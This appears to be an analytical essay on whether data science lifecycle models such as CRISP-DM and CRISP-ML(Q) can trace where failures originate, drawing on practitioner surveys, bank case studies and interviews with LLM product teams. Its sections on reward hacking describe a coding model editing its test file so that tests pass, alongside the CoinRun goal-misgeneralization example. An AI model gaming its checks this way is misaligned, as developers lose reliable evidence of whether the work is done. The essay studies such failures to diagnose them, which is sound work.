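# Whether data science lifecycle models can locate alignment failures

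## Lifecycle models, alignment failures and what it means to locate one

A lifecycle model, or process model, describes a data project as a series of named stages. For each stage, it lists the tasks, the files and documents people produce, and the stages they may move to next. Companies use these models to plan analytical work and explain it to clients. The best known is the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), a six-phase model from the late 1990s, when "data mining" was the usual name for searching business records for useful patterns.

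A stage chart also suggests that when a project goes wrong, investigators should find the stage at fault and redo it. This works well for ordinary data errors, but it is much less clear that it works for alignment failures, in which an AI system competently does something its developers did not intend. Modern language models go through several rounds of training, and each round may contribute to such a failure.

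### CRISP-DM

Three companies conceived CRISP-DM in late 1996, as Chapman, Clinton and colleagues recall in *CRISP-DM 1.0* (2000), the official guide. They were the carmaker Daimler-Benz, the software firm ISL (later part of SPSS) and NCR, which sold data warehouses. Each had developed its own approach to data mining by trial and error. They wanted a free standard that would spare newcomers the same process and persuade customers that the field was mature. A consortium followed a year later with European Commission funding. The Dutch insurer OHRA joined it and provided live projects for trials, though Colin Shearer, a co-author of the guide, counts OHRA among the founders in his article in the *Journal of Data Warehousing* (2000).

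The consortium drew on practice more than theory, but Chapman and colleagues wanted the tasks to cover every data mining application and to stay valid for modeling techniques not yet invented. So it is fair to try the model on systems its designers never saw.

CRISP-DM has four levels. The phases are the top level. Each phase contains generic tasks, such as "clean data", and each generic task has specialized versions, such as cleaning numeric values. The bottom level is the process instance, a record of what people did in one project. Anyone looking for a fault needs this record as well as the phases, because the phases only provide places to look.

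One of the guide's examples is customer churn, the loss of customers to competitors. Suppose a bank wants to reduce it. The project starts with *business understanding*. The analysts establish what the bank wants and how it will judge success (Shearer suggests a 10 percent cut in lost customers), and they review staff, data, legal limits and risks. Then they translate the business goal into a technical one, such as predicting with some minimum accuracy which customers will close their accounts in the next three months. The phase produces a statement of objectives, a project plan and separate success criteria for the business and for the prediction. Chapman and colleagues stress that these criteria differ, and that a team that neglects the business side may end up "producing the right answers to the wrong questions". They also suggest that the bank might do better to predict the loss of single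 products, because a prediction may come too late once a customer is ready to leave altogether.

In *data understanding* the analysts collect, describe and explore the account records, verify their quality, and write a report on each task. The quality check covers missing values, implausible combinations (teenagers with high incomes) and whether each column's values fit its meaning. *Data preparation* then turns the raw records into the dataset for modeling. The analysts select rows and columns, clean them, merge tables, reformat the data for their software, and construct new attributes, such as the fall in a customer's balance over six months. They also write a description of the dataset, with reasons for what they left out. The guide repeats a common estimate that preparation takes 50 to 70 percent of a project's time. Wirth and Hipp applied the model at DaimlerChrysler to choose the recipients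 of car advertisements. They had expected preparation to go badly, but their paper *CRISP-DM* reports that it was even slower and more error-prone than they had expected.

In *modeling*, the analysts choose a technique, perhaps a decision tree, and a way to test the model. They usually build the model on one group of customers and measure its errors on another. This phase produces the test design, the parameter settings, the models and a technical ranking of them. In *evaluation*, the analysts return to the bank's own question of whether acting on these predictions would keep customers. They approve a model, or none, and decide what to do next. In *deployment*, the bank might score its customers every month and send offers to those at risk of leaving. The team writes a deployment plan, a monitoring plan that includes the conditions for retiring the model, and a final report that reviews what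 went right and wrong.

The evaluation phase also includes the "review process" task, the closest thing in CRISP-DM to a procedure for locating faults. The team reviews each stage of the project, considering whether it was necessary and whether they carried it out as well as they could. They then list failures, misleading steps and alternatives. Chapman and colleagues include "unexpected paths in the process" among the things to look for, but they have no entry for failures caused by the combination of two stages that were each sound on their own.

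In the diagram of the six phases, arrows run both ways between business understanding and data understanding, because nobody can state a feasible problem without knowing something about the data. Arrows also run both ways between data preparation and modeling, because modeling exposes data problems and suggests new attributes. One-way arrows lead from data understanding to data preparation, from modeling to evaluation, and from evaluation both forward to deployment and back to business understanding. A circle around the phases represents the next project, which starts from the lessons of the last.

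These arrows mark the most frequent moves from one kind of work to another, but they do not record how a choice in one phase changes the effect of a choice in another. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that "relationships could exist between any data mining tasks", and they left most possible routes out to keep the model simple. Wirth and Hipp report that their managers took the diagram for a strict sequence and imposed tight deadlines, which led to poorer solutions, even though the documents state in several places that the phases are not sequential. They also observe that in real projects a phase is never completely finished before the next one starts, so the distinction between phases is not clear cut. They call this a rather academic question, which is probably true for planning, but it matters a good deal more to someone who wants to assign a failure to a phase.

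### Other lifecycle models

Four other models divide much the same work into different stages. The oldest is knowledge discovery in databases (KDD). *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, 1996) lists nine steps, of which data mining proper is only the seventh, and allows loops between any two. SEMMA stands for sample, explore, modify, model and assess, which are also the names of tabs in a commercial program, as SAS's *Data Mining and SEMMA* explains. SAS's *SEMMA* says it is not a methodology but a way of organizing the program's tools, and it leaves out the formulation of the problem. Microsoft's Team Data Science Process (TDSP) has five stages and ends with the customer's acceptance. Microsoft's *The Team Data Science Process lifecycle* recommends it for applications that use models "for predictive analytics", and the sample success metric in Microsoft's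 *The business understanding stage of the Team Data Science Process lifecycle* is an accuracy rate for churn prediction. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) describes a nine-stage workflow from inside Microsoft. This workflow differs usefully from CRISP-DM by giving data labeling and monitoring their own stages and by letting evaluation and monitoring lead back to any earlier stage.

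| CRISP-DM | KDD | SEMMA | TDSP | Nine-stage workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | 1. Understand the domain and goal | (none) | Business understanding | Model requirements |
| Data understanding | 2. Create a target dataset | Sample, explore | Data acquisition and understanding | Data collection |
| Data preparation | 3. Clean; 4. Reduce and project | Modify | Data acquisition and understanding; part of modeling | Data cleaning, data labeling, feature engineering |
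| Modeling | 5. Match goal to method; 6. Choose algorithm; 7. Mine the data | Model | Modeling | Model training |
| Evaluation | 8. Interpret patterns | Assess | Modeling | Model evaluation |
| Deployment | 9. Consolidate knowledge | (none) | Deployment, customer acceptance | Model deployment, model monitoring |

The alignment in the table is rough, and people who have attempted it disagree. *KDD, SEMMA and CRISP-DM*, a 2008 comparison by Azevedo and Santos, matches KDD's cleaning step with data understanding, although CRISP-DM puts its "clean data" task under data preparation. They also argue that SEMMA implicitly includes business understanding, since nobody can sample data sensibly without knowing the goal. Even if they are right, an investigator has nowhere to record a mistake in a step that the model leaves implicit.

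Lifecycle models can assign the same error to different stages. In the churn project, one such error would be a badly constructed attribute, such as a "fall in balance" that ignores transfers between a customer's own accounts. Under CRISP-DM, this error belongs to data preparation. Under TDSP, it belongs to modeling, which includes both feature engineering and training, according to Data Science PM's *Team Data Science Process*. Amershi and colleagues would put it in feature engineering, which they treat as a separate stage. A statement that a failure "came from stage X" is therefore always relative to a lifecycle model, and is informative only if that model separates the choices that matter.

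### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

CRISP-DM's glossary defines a model as the ability to predict a target attribute, although CRISP-DM also covers other work, such as dividing customers into segments. A churn model produces a score for each customer, and it typically fails by getting a score wrong. A language model that writes programs or operates other software takes long series of actions, which can go wrong even when every step is done skillfully. A system shows an alignment failure, rather than a lack of ability, when it could have written a working program but instead produces something that only appears to be one.

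Two kinds of alignment failure matter most here. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system scores well on a reward or test without doing what its developers meant the score to measure. For example, a coding system rewarded when all the tests pass may edit the test file so that they pass whatever the program does. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin.

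One way to tell them apart is to check how the training reward would score the bad behavior. Editing the test file earns full reward, so the reward was a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward would have penalized that behavior if the situation had come up in training. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favor either goal.

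Reward hacking resembles a fault in CRISP-DM's business understanding phase, where someone translated the real goal into a technical criterion and lost part of it. Goal misgeneralization resembles a fault in the data phases, where the quality check should establish whether the data cover all the required cases. These comparisons are useful, but they leave out the system's training history. A bad reward produces a hack only if the system also finds the loophole.

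### The stages of language-model training

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model assigns a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. The model learns grammar, facts and programming, along with whatever patterns of behavior the text contains. *Mid-training* continues in much the same way on a smaller, more selective dataset, often rich in mathematics, code or long documents. Developers differ on where pretraining ends and mid-training begins.

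*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves toward users and in tasks. Three methods account for much of it:

- In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developers collect demonstrations of good answers, which people or other models have written, and train the model to reproduce them. The technique is the same next-word prediction as before, with different text.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and uses a fixed copy of the earlier model as a reference to limit how far the new one drifts.
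- In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own answers or attempts at a task, and something scores them. The scorer may be an automatic test or a second model that imitates human judgments. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Developers combine and repeat these methods in different orders, and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. In RL, the model generates its own training material, whereas the other two methods usually use demonstrations or compared answers that exist before training starts. The reward in RL can therefore only strengthen behavior that earlier training has made the model at least somewhat likely to try. This matters for reward hacking because a model that never tries to edit a test file, for example, can't be rewarded for doing so.

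### Origin, detection and repair

People who say that a failure "comes from" a stage may mean any of three things. The *origin* is the stage that introduced the failure. The *detection* stage is the earliest one at which a test could show it, often well before anyone notices. The *repair* stage is the best one at which to remove it, given cost, reliability and damage to everything else. Identifying one of these stages does not necessarily identify the others, just as a doctor may be able to detect and treat a disease without knowing how the patient caught it.

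A simple error in the churn project shows how all three work. Suppose the bank's records have one column for customers who closed their accounts and another for customers who moved to a different branch, and the script that extracts the data swaps the two headings. The analysts then train a model that predicts who will move branches. Its test results look good because the test data has the same swapped headings. After deployment, the bank sends discounts to loyal customers who are only moving branches, and keeps losing the customers who close their accounts.

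The failure originates in data understanding, in the task "collect initial data". Comparing the task's input with its output shows this, because the bank's database was right and the extract was wrong. The failure can first be detected in the same phase, under "verify data quality". If 11,000 customers appear under "closed" and the bank knows that it lost 6,000 last year, a simple count reveals the problem before anyone has built a model. The repair belongs to data preparation, where the task "clean data" covers problems found by the quality check. The analysts swap the headings and rerun the later phases. They could instead apply a fix in a later phase, such as removing recent movers from the mailing list every month, but the model would still predict the wrong thing.

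CRISP-DM even has a document for each answer: the data collection report, the data quality report and the data cleaning report. An investigator with a complete set could locate the error on the chart. This works because one stage received sound material and passed on faulty material, which the later stages merely carried along. A different algorithm or a larger sample would not have removed the fault.

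In a different version of the example, the analysts leave out customers with less than a year's history during data preparation, since half of their columns are empty. Later the bank buys an online competitor, and the deployment team applies the model to the competitor's customers, nearly all of whom are new. The predictions are poor. Leaving out new customers would have done no harm if the bank had scored only established ones, and scoring new customers might have worked if the training data had included them. This is an interaction between stages, meaning that the effect of a choice at one stage depends on what people did at another. Correcting either choice removes the failure, so the test of changing one thing at a time picks out two stages and gives no reason to prefer one. It is sensible to hold the deployment team responsible, because they acted later and should have read the dataset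 description, but that does not settle which stage caused the failure.

Users of lifecycle models have met milder versions of this. Wirth and Hipp admit that members of their team sometimes failed to pass on information, and that colleagues then worked from false assumptions. Amershi and colleagues describe products with several machine-learning models in which improving one model can make the whole product worse because the others are still tuned to its earlier behavior, so the obvious repair of fixing the weak model may do damage.

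More stages could be responsible when a language model edits its tests. The reward designers counted only passing tests, and the engineers who built the RL environment left the test file editable. Pretraining taught the model how test files work, and fine-tuning may have made it more or less inclined to use that knowledge. One of these choices may have been decisive, or the behavior may have needed several of them together. If it needed several, the stage that introduced it, the stage where a test could first have shown it and the stage where developers can best remove it may all be different, or no single stage may have introduced it. The question is whether a lifecycle model can still locate a failure, in any of the three senses, when several stages produce it jointly.

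## How practitioners use lifecycle models

Practitioners can trace a fault with a lifecycle model only if the people who did the project kept a record of each stage and agree on where one stage ended and the next began. CRISP-DM could recommend both practices but had no way to enforce them.

### How many people follow one

Surveys give very different figures for how many practitioners know or use CRISP-DM. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (Martinez, Viles and Olaizola, 2022) questioned 237 data professionals through LinkedIn and found that only a quarter knew it. The paper contrasts this with two polls in which nearly half of the respondents used it, one by KDnuggets, a website for data miners, and one by Jeffrey Saltz, who studies how data science teams work. *Leveraging XP and CRISP-DM for Agile Data Science Projects* (Shimaoka, Ferreira and Goldman, 2025) reports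 heavy use of CRISP-DM in one team at Elo7, a Brazilian online marketplace for handmade goods.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets, 2014 | Visitors to a data mining website | Main methodology | 43% CRISP-DM |
| Saltz's poll | 109 people | Framework the team uses | Nearly half CRISP-DM |
| Saltz and colleagues, 2018 | Professionals in companies and non-profits | Whether they follow an explicit process | 82% did not |
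| Corinium Intelligence | Nearly 800 data and analytics leaders | Whether the organization has standardized processes | 48% did |
| Martinez and colleagues, September 2021 | 237 LinkedIn users in 35 countries | Methodologies they know or have used | 25% CRISP-DM, 65% Agile DS Lifecycle |
| The same survey | The same people | Whether they usually follow a methodology | 25% yes, 29% depending on the project |
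| Shimaoka and colleagues, February 2023 | 13 members of one team | How often they do the tasks in CRISP-DM | 86% of answers "frequently" or "always" |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. Someone who once learned CRISP-DM but has no fixed method could reasonably name it as their main methodology, and could also truthfully say that they do not usually follow one. The LinkedIn question about particular methodologies is even less precise, because respondents could tick a method they had used or one they had only heard of. I would not read much into the 65 percent figure for the Agile DS Lifecycle, a method from a 2017 book.

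 Some respondents probably recognized "agile", the general name for developing software in short cycles, rather than that particular framework.

The respondents also differed. Readers of a data mining website are more likely than most to have encountered a data mining standard. In the LinkedIn sample, only 27 percent were data scientists, and the rest included data engineers, business analysts and software developers. Martinez and colleagues warn that their sample was not random and that the mix of professions may have skewed their result.

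The Elo7 figure is a share of answers, although the abstract reports it as 86 percent "of the team", which would be 11.2 people. The questionnaire had 20 questions about activities in the six phases, and respondents rated how often they did each one. Nearly everyone who builds predictive models cleans data and checks the results, whether or not they have heard of CRISP-DM. High ratings therefore show that the work overlaps with the list of tasks, but not that anyone uses the list to organize the work.

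Some team members at Elo7 regarded data preparation tasks as part of modeling. The team also did some of its evaluation after deployment, by showing two versions of a feature to different groups of users and comparing the results. Two colleagues using the same lifecycle model could therefore agree on which line of code was wrong but assign it to different stages.

### What people change

In published projects, people adapt these models more often than they apply them as written. *Adaptations of data mining methodologies* (2020) reviews 207 publications from 1997 to 2018, selected from 1,715. Researchers or practitioners applied a methodology as written in 71 of the 207 and adapted it in 136. Unmodified use fell from 40 percent of publications in the first decade (20 of 50) to 32 percent in the second (51 of 157). The review's conclusion describes unmodified use as predominant before 2008,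 but its counts show that adaptation was already more common.

The adaptations range from small to drastic. In 34 publications, people adjusted tasks within the existing phases, often for a single case such as detecting intrusions on a computer network. In 58 they added substantial new elements, and in 44 they combined the methodology with another one, for example from software engineering. The reviewers conclude that the standard models neglect deployment, especially the work of integrating a trained model into a company's software and daily routine. People also adapted the models to handle larger datasets or to bring in expert knowledge. The reviewers do not list finding the source of a project's failures among the purposes.

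These counts are weak evidence about ordinary practice, because the reviewers scored each publication on how fully it presented a methodology and rejected those with key steps missing. This excluded any team that improvised and wrote up only its results. The 71 publications are a third of those that described a methodology.

*Current approaches for executing big data science projects* (Saltz and Krasteva, 2022) reviews 68 more recent studies of how teams run data science projects. Of these, 27 concern workflows, mostly adaptations of CRISP-DM, and 26 concern agile methods. Most of the agile studies argue for the benefits of these methods without evaluating them in a real project. The review also criticizes CRISP-DM for giving little guidance on when to return to an earlier phase, repeat the current one or move on. This is a serious weakness for locating faults, because a team whose model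 fails its evaluation needs to know how far back to go.

### Two banks

In her doctoral thesis *FIN-DM*, which incorporates the 207-publication review, Plotnikova (2021) studied a bank in Northern Europe whose data mining department used CRISP-DM. She read the documentation for six projects, about 15 percent of the department's portfolio, and held eight interviews with data scientists and project managers. The projects included modeling which customers were likely to buy a product, dividing private customers into small segments, and analyzing how the bank processed loans. She identified 18 gaps between CRISP-DM and what the staff needed.

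Several of these gaps affect the search for faults. The first concerns how phases depend on one another. Interviewees described constantly returning to business understanding, because findings in the data changed what the business wanted, which in turn required different data. In the loan project, the staff merged business understanding, data understanding and data preparation into one activity. This was probably sensible, but it removed the handovers that an investigator would want to inspect. The swapped column headings in the churn example were easy to locate only because there was such a handover.

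Requirements also turned up late. One team learned that its model would have to score cases very quickly once deployed, and chose a modeling technique with this in mind. If the team had missed this requirement, which belonged in the business understanding phase, a choice made during modeling would have caused the model to fail in deployment. CRISP-DM has phases that cover each of these facts, but Plotnikova found no specific tasks for keeping requirements up to date during the project.

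CRISP-DM also puts technical and business tests in separate phases, but the bank's staff usually ran them together. For customer segments, the technical measures could mislead, because clearly separate groups may be of no use to the bank, while overlapping groups may be commercially interesting. Interviewees also complained that CRISP-DM does not explain how to test a model under real conditions, so they ran pilots, which can reveal failures that neither kind of test would show.

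The staff had also added peer reviews with checklists, because CRISP-DM has no procedure for quality assurance throughout a project. Reviewers checked the handling of private data, the project's scope and target, the input data, the modeling method and the code. These reviews are the closest the thesis comes to a method for locating faults, and they should work well when one item is wrong by itself. They are less likely to catch a case like the bank that trained its model without new customers and then applied it to them. Both the dataset and the code could pass unless a reviewer compared the training data with the intended use. Discussing the need to return to the first step, one practitioner said that CRISP-DM "does not tell you what to do".

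Plotnikova recorded perceived gaps at a single bank, and eight interviews are too few to show how common they are. Still, her interviewees were describing a model they worked with. This is less true of the other bank study, *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (Haakman, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), which asked 17 interviewees at ING to describe the stages of a recent project and compared their answers with CRISP-DM, TDSP and Microsoft's nine-stage workflow. One participant later pointed out that ING had no standard method for developing machine-learning systems. The comparison therefore shows where the work differed from the published models, but not where a model failed to meet its users' needs.

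Haakman and colleagues list five stages that earlier lifecycle models overlook:

- data collection, including the formal requests for access to sensitive records;
- a feasibility study, which ends in a decision to continue or stop;
- documentation, which colleagues review;
- model monitoring after deployment;
- model risk assessment, in which the developers and a separate team check a model against regulations, ethics and the bank's own values.

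CRISP-DM includes data collection as a task and a monitoring plan as an output, and Microsoft's workflow has stages for both activities, so "overlook" is too strong a word for these two. Haakman and colleagues acknowledge the overlap for data collection but argue that its difficulties deserve more prominence. Their case is stronger for risk assessment, which none of the three models includes as a stage.

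One team in the ING interviews kept a spreadsheet that listed the training data, validation data, preprocessing steps and model for every version. This is close to CRISP-DM's process instance. If version 12 works and version 13 does not, an investigator can compare the two rows and see what changed.

Such a record is harder to maintain when the work passes between teams. In some ING projects, one team built a prototype in Python and another rewrote it in Java for deployment. Interviewees said that the preprocessing had to match in both environments, and that different hardware or platform settings could change a model's behavior. If the two versions of the preprocessing differ, the mismatch may cause a failure even though each version is reasonable by itself, and a spreadsheet that covers only the prototype will not show the mismatch.

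Documentation also takes time. One IT manager at ING estimated that people spent 70 percent of their time writing documents to explain that their code complied with the rules. This is only one person's estimate, and it probably reflects frustration, but it suggests that a bank may produce many documents for its risk department without recording the small choices that someone would need to reconstruct a failure.

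### Entangled components

Even complete records may not be enough to isolate a fault when models are entangled, meaning that improving one can make the whole product worse. Amershi and colleagues reported this problem at Microsoft in a study that combined interviews with a survey of 551 software engineers. Haakman and colleagues summarize the finding as meaning that engineers often need to develop and train such models together.

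In ordinary software, engineers can often specify what a component should do and test it alone. If it meets the specification, they look for the fault elsewhere. Learned components are harder to separate. Suppose the bank in the churn example uses one model to estimate customers' incomes and a second to predict, partly from those estimates, who will leave. The income model underestimates what self-employed people earn. The churn model was trained on these estimates, so it has learned how customers with those estimates behave.

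An analyst now corrects the income model. Its estimates improve, but the churn predictions get worse because self-employed customers look like a different group. Undoing the correction restores the churn predictions, so testing only the latest change would identify the correction as the cause, even though it was an improvement. One could equally blame the original error in the incomes, or the decision to train the churn model on them. The best repair is probably to keep the correction and retrain the churn model, although nothing was wrong with the way the analysts first trained it.

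Amershi and colleagues studied components inside products, not successive rounds of training on one model, so their finding applies to the training of language models only by analogy. But it shows that the problem of joint causes is older than language models and arises in fairly ordinary systems.

### Teams that build on language models

The problem has become more visible as companies build products around language models. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap*. The practitioners worked on products such as a medical documentation system, a legal research tool and a creative writing assistant, in organizations ranging from tiny startups to very large companies. Most used an API, which let their software send requests to an existing model run by someone else. They wrote the instructions to the model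 (the prompt), designed the user interface, and often built a retrieval step that finds relevant documents for the model to use.

Seventeen of the 19 described what the researchers call the results-actionability gap, meaning they had evaluation results but could not turn them into improvements. Sometimes the result was too vague. One woman who tested a chatbot found it patronizing, and the team accepted this but could not tell whether to change the tone of the prompt, the length of the answers or the chatbot's persona. Other results were precise, but their cause was unclear. A participant whose system scored 4.6 out of ten said it was very difficult to improve without knowing what had produced the score. Another asked, "Which dials do I change?" Van der Maden and colleagues do not count these two difficulties separately, so it is unclear how many of the 17 failed to trace a fault.

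Some participants had ways to trace an alignment failure. A data scientist described building a separate set of tests when the problem lay in a combination of six things rather than in the language model. They also used a form of hazard analysis to link each test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed. This narrows the search, although a missed requirement may still have several causes. Other teams asked specialists such as lawyers to examine outputs, or gave users a menu of reasons for dissatisfaction because a thumbs-down revealed too little.

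Teams responded less effectively when tracing failed. One team sometimes found it easier to start again. Another participant asked what to do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness (how far the retrieved documents support an answer) and got no plan beyond "monitor for trends". Teams also released products with known problems when evaluation came too late.

van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one variable at a time, measuring the effect, and recording whether to keep the change or reverse it. This is good basic practice, and much better than changing everything at once. The evidence for it in the interviews is thin, however. They illustrate it mainly with a team that did the opposite and repeatedly had to start over, and they did not test whether teams that follow the advice find more causes.

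The method can also mislead when causes combine, as they did with the bank's new customers. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer only when the retrieval step returns an outdated document and the prompt tells the model to trust every document, fixing either component will correct the answer. The team will keep whichever fix it tries first and may record that component as the cause, even though the other contributed too.

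The opposite case is worse, where both faults are present and either is enough to produce the wrong answer. The team corrects the prompt, sees no improvement and reverses the change, then does the same with the retrieval step. Neither component now appears to be at fault. Testing both corrections together would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With six components and one alternative setting for each, six trials cover all the single changes, but there are 64 combinations, including the original.

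Language models can answer the same request differently each time, which adds to the work. One participant described a model that worked "two times in five". If a change raises the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, a team needs roughly 100 runs of each version to have a good chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. That many runs is practical for an automatic test, but much less so when a doctor or lawyer has to judge every answer.

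For most of these teams, the language model was also a single component that they could replace but not inspect. They could establish that a failure disappeared when they switched models, but not whether it came from pretraining, post-training or both, because they had neither the training data nor the earlier checkpoints. Their experience is good evidence about detection and repair in finished products, but almost no evidence about where in training a failure originates.

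Even larger organizations with more resources have trouble evaluating their language-model products. van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3 percent of teams had proper mechanisms for evaluating these products. A team without such a mechanism may not get as far as asking what caused a failure.

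*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-person university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. A researcher joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, attended daily meetings, read the team's messages and recorded 70.8 hours of observation. This team also fine-tuned its model, so it controlled a training stage that the API users did not.

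The team could not get enough example conversations from teaching experts, so it augmented the data by generating more from those it had. It developed the evaluation criteria with the experts and combined their judgments with those of the developers and another language model. In CRISP-DM a team sets its success criteria at the start, but here they developed alongside the system. If the training data and the criteria both change between two evaluations, a better score may reflect a better chatbot, different criteria or both. The team would have to rescore the old version under the new criteria to find out.

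Szymanski and colleagues studied expert involvement, and their research questions do not concern how teams trace faults, but their method would suit a study of that. An observer can record what a team suspected first, which tests it ran and when it changed its mind. People tend to tidy up these details when they describe a project months later.

### Whether a lifecycle model helps people find faults

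None of these studies reports testing whether a lifecycle model helps people find the source of a failure. The nearest evidence is from Martinez and colleagues, who found that respondents who follow a methodology attached more importance to project risks, version control, deployment, and data security and privacy than those who do not. Version control, which means keeping every earlier state of the code or data, makes it much easier to find the change that preceded a failure. But the respondents were rating importance, not reporting how they had solved a problem. The difference between the groups may exist because a methodology makes people more careful or because careful organizations are more likely to adopt one.

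In the 2018 survey by Saltz and colleagues, 85 percent of respondents thought a better and more consistent process would make their projects more effective. Their opinion is a reason to test whether such a process helps, but it can't replace the test.

Interviewers also usually have no independent way to check a diagnosis, even when the participant is candid. A developer who says that a failure came from the prompt may be right, or may have changed the prompt first and stopped looking. Interviews and surveys can establish which records people keep, where they look for faults and which boundaries between stages they ignore in practice, but not whether they located the faults correctly.

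It would not be especially difficult to test directly whether lifecycle models help teams find faults. Researchers could plant faults in a project, some originating in one stage and others in a combination of two, and give that project to several teams. All the teams would receive the same records, but only half would receive them arranged by the stages of a lifecycle model. Comparing how often the two groups found the faults would show whether the stages help or whether success depends mostly on having good records.

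## Process models extended for machine learning

A team can record a fault in a lifecycle model only if the model has a place for it. Researchers and standards bodies have extended CRISP-DM and its relatives for machine learning, and their documents show which faults they expected. Three cases from earlier make a reasonable test:

- a reward that counts passing tests, given to a model that can edit the test file;
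- the CoinRun levels, which always put the coin at the far right and so fit two goals equally well;
- the bank that trained its model without new customers and then scored new customers, an effect that spans two stages.

People are more likely to miss a fault if the form has no place for it. But including a place does not guarantee that anyone will fill it in, and the bank staff Plotnikova interviewed merged whole phases when it suited them.

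### CRISP-ML(Q)

The closest successor to CRISP-DM is CRISP-ML(Q), where the Q stands for quality assurance. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* for models that run inside a product for a long time. They found that CRISP-DM ends too early for such models and describes tasks without giving methods for checking that people did them well.

In the quality loop, the team writes down the requirements and constraints of each phase, derives specific tasks from them, and lists what could go wrong in each task. If a risk is acceptable, the work continues. Otherwise, the team applies a countermeasure and assesses the risk again. For example, when analysts fill in missing values, the replacements may create patterns that the real data lack. The countermeasure is to compare models trained with several replacement methods.

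The first phase, *business and data understanding*, merges two phases of CRISP-DM because the available data often change what the business can ask for. The team sets three kinds of success criteria. In one example, a factory wants to replace manual quality checks that fail 3 percent of the time. The business criterion is a failure rate below 3 percent, the machine-learning criterion is accuracy above 97 percent, and the economic criterion might be the saving per part.

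A project can adopt a bad objective by choosing the wrong metric. If only 2 percent of parts are defective, a model that approves every part is 98 percent accurate but finds no defects. The remedy is to measure the share of defective parts that the model catches, which Studer and colleagues mention as another metric data scientists might optimize. They want a project's success criteria to agree with one another, so a careful reviewer could find the problem before anyone trained a model.

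In *data preparation*, the team selects, cleans and standardizes the data and constructs new attributes. The main warning for this phase is about spurious correlations. One image classifier recognized horses very well because it relied on a copyright tag in the horse pictures. This is a simpler form of the CoinRun problem, since the tag appeared with horses in the pictures just as the coin appeared at the far right in the levels. Studer and colleagues recommend that a domain expert review the model using explanation methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output. If the tag is highlighted, an expert can easily see that the classifier is relying on the wrong feature. An agent's goal is harder to highlight, because it shows only in what the agent does over many steps.

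In *modeling*, the team chooses the objective, the quantity that the model is trained to improve. Studer and colleagues call it a proxy and want the team to adjust it to the business criteria. A bad reward can therefore come from business and data understanding, if the success criterion was already wrong, or from modeling, if the criterion was right but the training objective departed from it. A team can tell which by comparing the document that records the criterion with the one that records the objective.

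The comparison does not settle the test-file case, though. "All tests pass" is a fair proxy for "the program works" as long as the model cannot change the tests. The training environment determines whether it can, and CRISP-ML(Q) has no task for designing that environment.

Modeling also produces the best records for tracing faults. The team notes the algorithm, data, settings, software versions and random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training). It repeats training with different seeds and logs which changes helped. Pretraining gets only a brief mention, as an option for teams with few labeled examples.

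For *evaluation*, a separate team ideally collects the test data by a separate procedure. Such data would probably have exposed the horse classifier's reliance on the tag, because pictures from another collection might not carry it. If the model misses its success criteria, the team returns to modeling or data preparation, or stops the project. In *deployment*, the team tries the model under increasingly realistic conditions and keeps a fallback ready.

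The last phase, *monitoring and maintenance*, is the main addition. A model goes stale when new data stop resembling its training data, perhaps because conditions changed, a sensor aged or a system update altered the units of a signal. The team compares statistics of the incoming data with those of the training data, then decides whether to update the model. The bank would have caught its mistake in this phase at the latest, because the competitor's customers differed so much from those in the training data.

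That check works because it compares two stages directly. It would help much less in the test-file case, because requests for programs look the same whether or not the model cheats. Apart from this check, CRISP-ML(Q) has no obvious place to record an effect that spans stages. The quality loop attaches each risk to one task, and the routes back to earlier phases help only after someone suspects one of those phases. Studer and colleagues warn that they did not design the process for safety-critical systems.

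### Sources of harm by stage

Another approach starts from the harm and works back to the stage that caused it. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use two invented cases to argue that "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis. In the first, a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and collecting more pictures of women improves it because it lacked examples. In the second, a hiring model rates female candidates too low, and collecting more data on women does not help. The model learned from human ratings, a stand-in for the candidates' real ability, and the new ratings repeat the same prejudice.

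They divide the sources of harm into six:

- *Historical bias*: the data are accurate, but the world they describe conflicts with the values people want the model to serve.
- *Representation bias*: the development data contain too few examples of some of the people or cases the model will meet.
- *Measurement bias*: a feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real quantity, such as arrests for crimes.
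- *Aggregation bias*: one model covers groups that need different ones.
- *Evaluation bias*: the test data or the performance measure do not suit the intended use.
- *Deployment bias*: people use or interpret the finished system in inappropriate ways, as a judge might with a risk score.

A reward that measures the intended goal poorly fits well under what Suresh and Guttag call measurement bias. The CoinRun failure fits under representation bias, since the coin was always at the end of the level in training. However, Suresh and Guttag expect a model to be more uncertain where it has few examples, and the CoinRun agent still navigated competently when it ran past the coin.

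The bank's new customers are also a case of representation bias, which Suresh and Guttag define by comparing the population in the development data with the population on which people use the model. One of their examples is data from Boston applied to Indianapolis. Applying the definition therefore requires facts from two stages, but they place the bias at the point where someone defines and samples the development population. An investigator following their account would attribute the bank's failure to sampling, even though the sample was harmless until the bank bought a competitor.

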